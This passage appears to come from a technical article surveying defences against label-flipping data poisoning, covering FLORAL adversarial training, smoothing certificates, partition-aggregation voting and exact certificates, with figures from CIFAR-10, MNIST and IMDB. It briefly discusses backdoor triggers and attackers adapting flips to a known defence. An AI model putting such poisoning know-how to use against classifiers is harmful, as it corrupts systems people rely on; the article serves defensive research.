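At 40%, the SVM was 15 points worse with relabelling than with no defence. Clustered flips would explain this, though that is an inference. Relabelling could also fail on features learned from contaminated labels, since Dey and Islam found that such features can put mislabelled images among neighbours that share the false label.

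### Training against simulated flips

FLORAL is a form of adversarial training, in which the provider attacks its own model during training. It starts from a kernel SVM and repeats three steps:

1. Rank the training points by αᵢ, their weight in the SVM's solution.
2. Flip the labels of a few points, chosen at random from those at the top of the ranking.
3. Adjust the αᵢ by one small step that reduces the training objective on these labels.

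Bal and colleagues report that when the training labels were already contaminated, this procedure corrected 25% to 35% of the false ones. This is probably because a falsely labelled point far from the boundary tends to get a large αᵢ, so the simulated attacker often picks it, and flipping its label again restores the true one.

Both tests attacked an RBF-kernel SVM with flips chosen using a different model, so they amount to transferred attacks. Bal and colleagues don't present them that way, and they leave transfer attacks based on SVMs to future work. The flips on IMDB came from RoBERTa. The second test used 2,000 artificial points in two interlocking crescents and flipped the labels of points far from a linear classifier's boundary.

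On the crescents, FLORAL raised final accuracy from 71.7% to 76.8% with 25% of labels flipped. On IMDB it gained about half a percentage point at most. There was less to gain there, because the undefended SVM lost only five points when 40% of labels were false, compared with 14 for RoBERTa. Some of the SVM's resistance may come from its features, particularly if RoBERTa learned them from clean labels.

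These results don't show how well FLORAL would work against a stronger attack. Bal and colleagues report that it also helped against alfa, alfa-tilt and the attack by Paudice and colleagues, but they acknowledge that its effectiveness may vary. An attacker who knows how FLORAL works could look for label flips that it handles badly.

### Smoothing over random flips

For a single prediction, a certificate gives a number r such that changing r or fewer training labels cannot alter that prediction. This holds whichever surrogate the attacker used to choose the flips, and even if they used none, so the defender doesn't need to guess the attack.

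Rosenfeld and colleagues obtain certificates by smoothing, which works like a vote. Imagine retraining a model many times, each time after flipping every label with a small probability q, and taking the majority prediction for a new message. If an attacker has changed r labels beforehand, the noisy copies of the training set look much the same as they would have without the attack. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that the majority can't change as long as

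r ≤ log(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) · log(q/(1 − q)))

where p is the majority's share of the vote. With q = 0.3 and a share of 99%, the prediction withstands 4 flips. To withstand 100, the minority's share would have to be below about 10⁻³⁰, which no feasible number of retraining runs could establish.

Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid retraining by using a least-squares classifier, whose score for a new message is a weighted sum of the training labels. They can then bound the minority's share without drawing random labels. The features have to come from a source the attacker can't influence, such as a network trained on the inputs alone.

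One test of the method used 1,800 training photographs of dogs and fish. Simple attacks could change more than 99% of an undefended model's predictions by flipping at most 23 training labels per prediction. The smoothed model classified 81.3% of the test images correctly, with a guarantee that no 23 flips could change any one of those predictions. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, it classified half the test images correctly with the same guarantee for 175 flips.

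### Voting among separately trained models

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) gets larger guarantees with a simpler method. It divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on the labels in each part, and combines the models' predictions by vote. Each label belongs to only one part, so a flip can change at most one vote. This holds for any type of model, including deep networks.

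Suppose 50 models vote 40 to 10 that a message is spam. Each flip that moves one vote from spam to legitimate narrows the lead of 30 by two, so 15 flips could produce a tie. Levine and Feizi number the classes and break ties in favour of the lower number, so the prediction withstands 15 flips if spam has the lower number and 14 if it has the higher.

Levine and Feizi sort the inputs without using the labels, then assign them to the models in turn, so that an attacker cannot move points between parts by changing labels. The models can share features learned from all the unlabelled inputs, so each stays reasonably accurate even with few labels.

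Using more models allows larger guarantees but leaves each model fewer labels to learn from. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 models to 1,000 raised the number of flips that predictions on half the test images could withstand from 25 to 392, and lowered clean accuracy from 90.9% to 89.0%. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) describes later variants that train on overlapping or random subsets. The guarantee also covers backdoors, provided the trigger doesn't already fool models trained on clean data.

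### Exact certificates for neural networks

Smoothing and voting can understate how many flips a prediction withstands. Levine and Feizi, for example, assume that a single flip is always enough to change a model's vote. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues instead calculate the worst case exactly in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024). An extremely wide neural network trained with the hinge loss behaves like an SVM with a particular kernel, the neural tangent kernel, so they write the conditions for a trained SVM as constraints on the labels and the αᵢ and search for the most harmful flips with integer programming. The method works for SVMs with any kernel, but only for a few hundred labelled points.

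Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) extend this to full image datasets in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* by making C very small. They prove that every αᵢ then equals C, whatever the labels. With regularisation this strong, the SVM becomes the centroid classifier and label flips transfer almost perfectly between linear models.

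In this case the worst attack on a prediction is easy to find. Each training label raises or lowers the score by a fixed amount, and the attacker flips the labels that contribute most. If five labels contribute 4, 3, 2, 2 and 1, the score is 12. Flipping the first label lowers it to 4, and flipping the second as well lowers it to −2, which changes the prediction. The prediction therefore withstands one flip. Logistic regression should withstand about as many flips when C is small enough, although the theorem covers only the SVM.

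On CIFAR-10, a single model of this kind still had useful certified accuracy at 1,000 flips, while Levine and Feizi's 1,000-model vote can't certify anything beyond 500. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also used exact certificates for the separate models in a vote. With squared-loss models on CIFAR-10, the median correctly classified image withstood 219 flips when 10 models voted and 173 when 1,000 did, so dividing the data very finely may be unnecessary. Both figures are below the 392 from Levine and Feizi's own 1,000 models, so the choice of base model matters at least as much. The certificates are exact only for infinitely wide networks and approximate for real ones.

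### How the guarantees compare with a 30% attack

The transfer experiments on SVMs and logistic regression mostly flipped 30% of the training labels. The table shows how many flips the median test image withstands under each defence.

| Defence | Dataset | Flips withstood | Share of training labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing (Rosenfeld) | CIFAR-10 | 175 | 0.35% |
| Voting, 1,000 models (Levine) | CIFAR-10 | 392 | 0.78% |
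| Voting, 3,000 models (Levine) | MNIST | 645 | 1.1% |
| Voting with exact certificates, 10 models (Mohgaonkar) | CIFAR-10 | 219 | 0.44% |

All of these are far below 30%. The three CIFAR-10 figures are also below the 500 flips (1% of that dataset's labels) that FLIP used to make a ResNet-32 misclassify 87% of triggered images. One exception is telling handwritten 1s from 7s, where a specialised version of Levine and Feizi's method guarantees 95.5% accuracy against 5,952 flips, or 46% of the labels. The two digits look so different that a model can probably separate the images into two groups without labels, and needs labels only to identify which digit each group contains.

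A 30% attack won't necessarily defeat these defences, because a certificate guarantees only a minimum level of robustness. It also allows the attacker to choose different flips for each test image, whereas an availability attack must harm all predictions with a single set of flips. Sabanayagam and colleagues calculated the worst case for a single set on small graph datasets and found that extra flips did little further harm over a middle range of budgets. It would be useful to test smoothing and voting on spam data with transferred flips at 30%, but none of these four papers reports such a test.

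The small guarantees may still be enough against a spammer with a few accounts, who is unlikely to control even 1% of a large provider's labels. But with Levine and Feizi's method, a prediction can withstand at most half as many flips as there are models, so a provider with a million labels would need at least 20,000 models to guarantee any prediction against flips in 1% of those labels.
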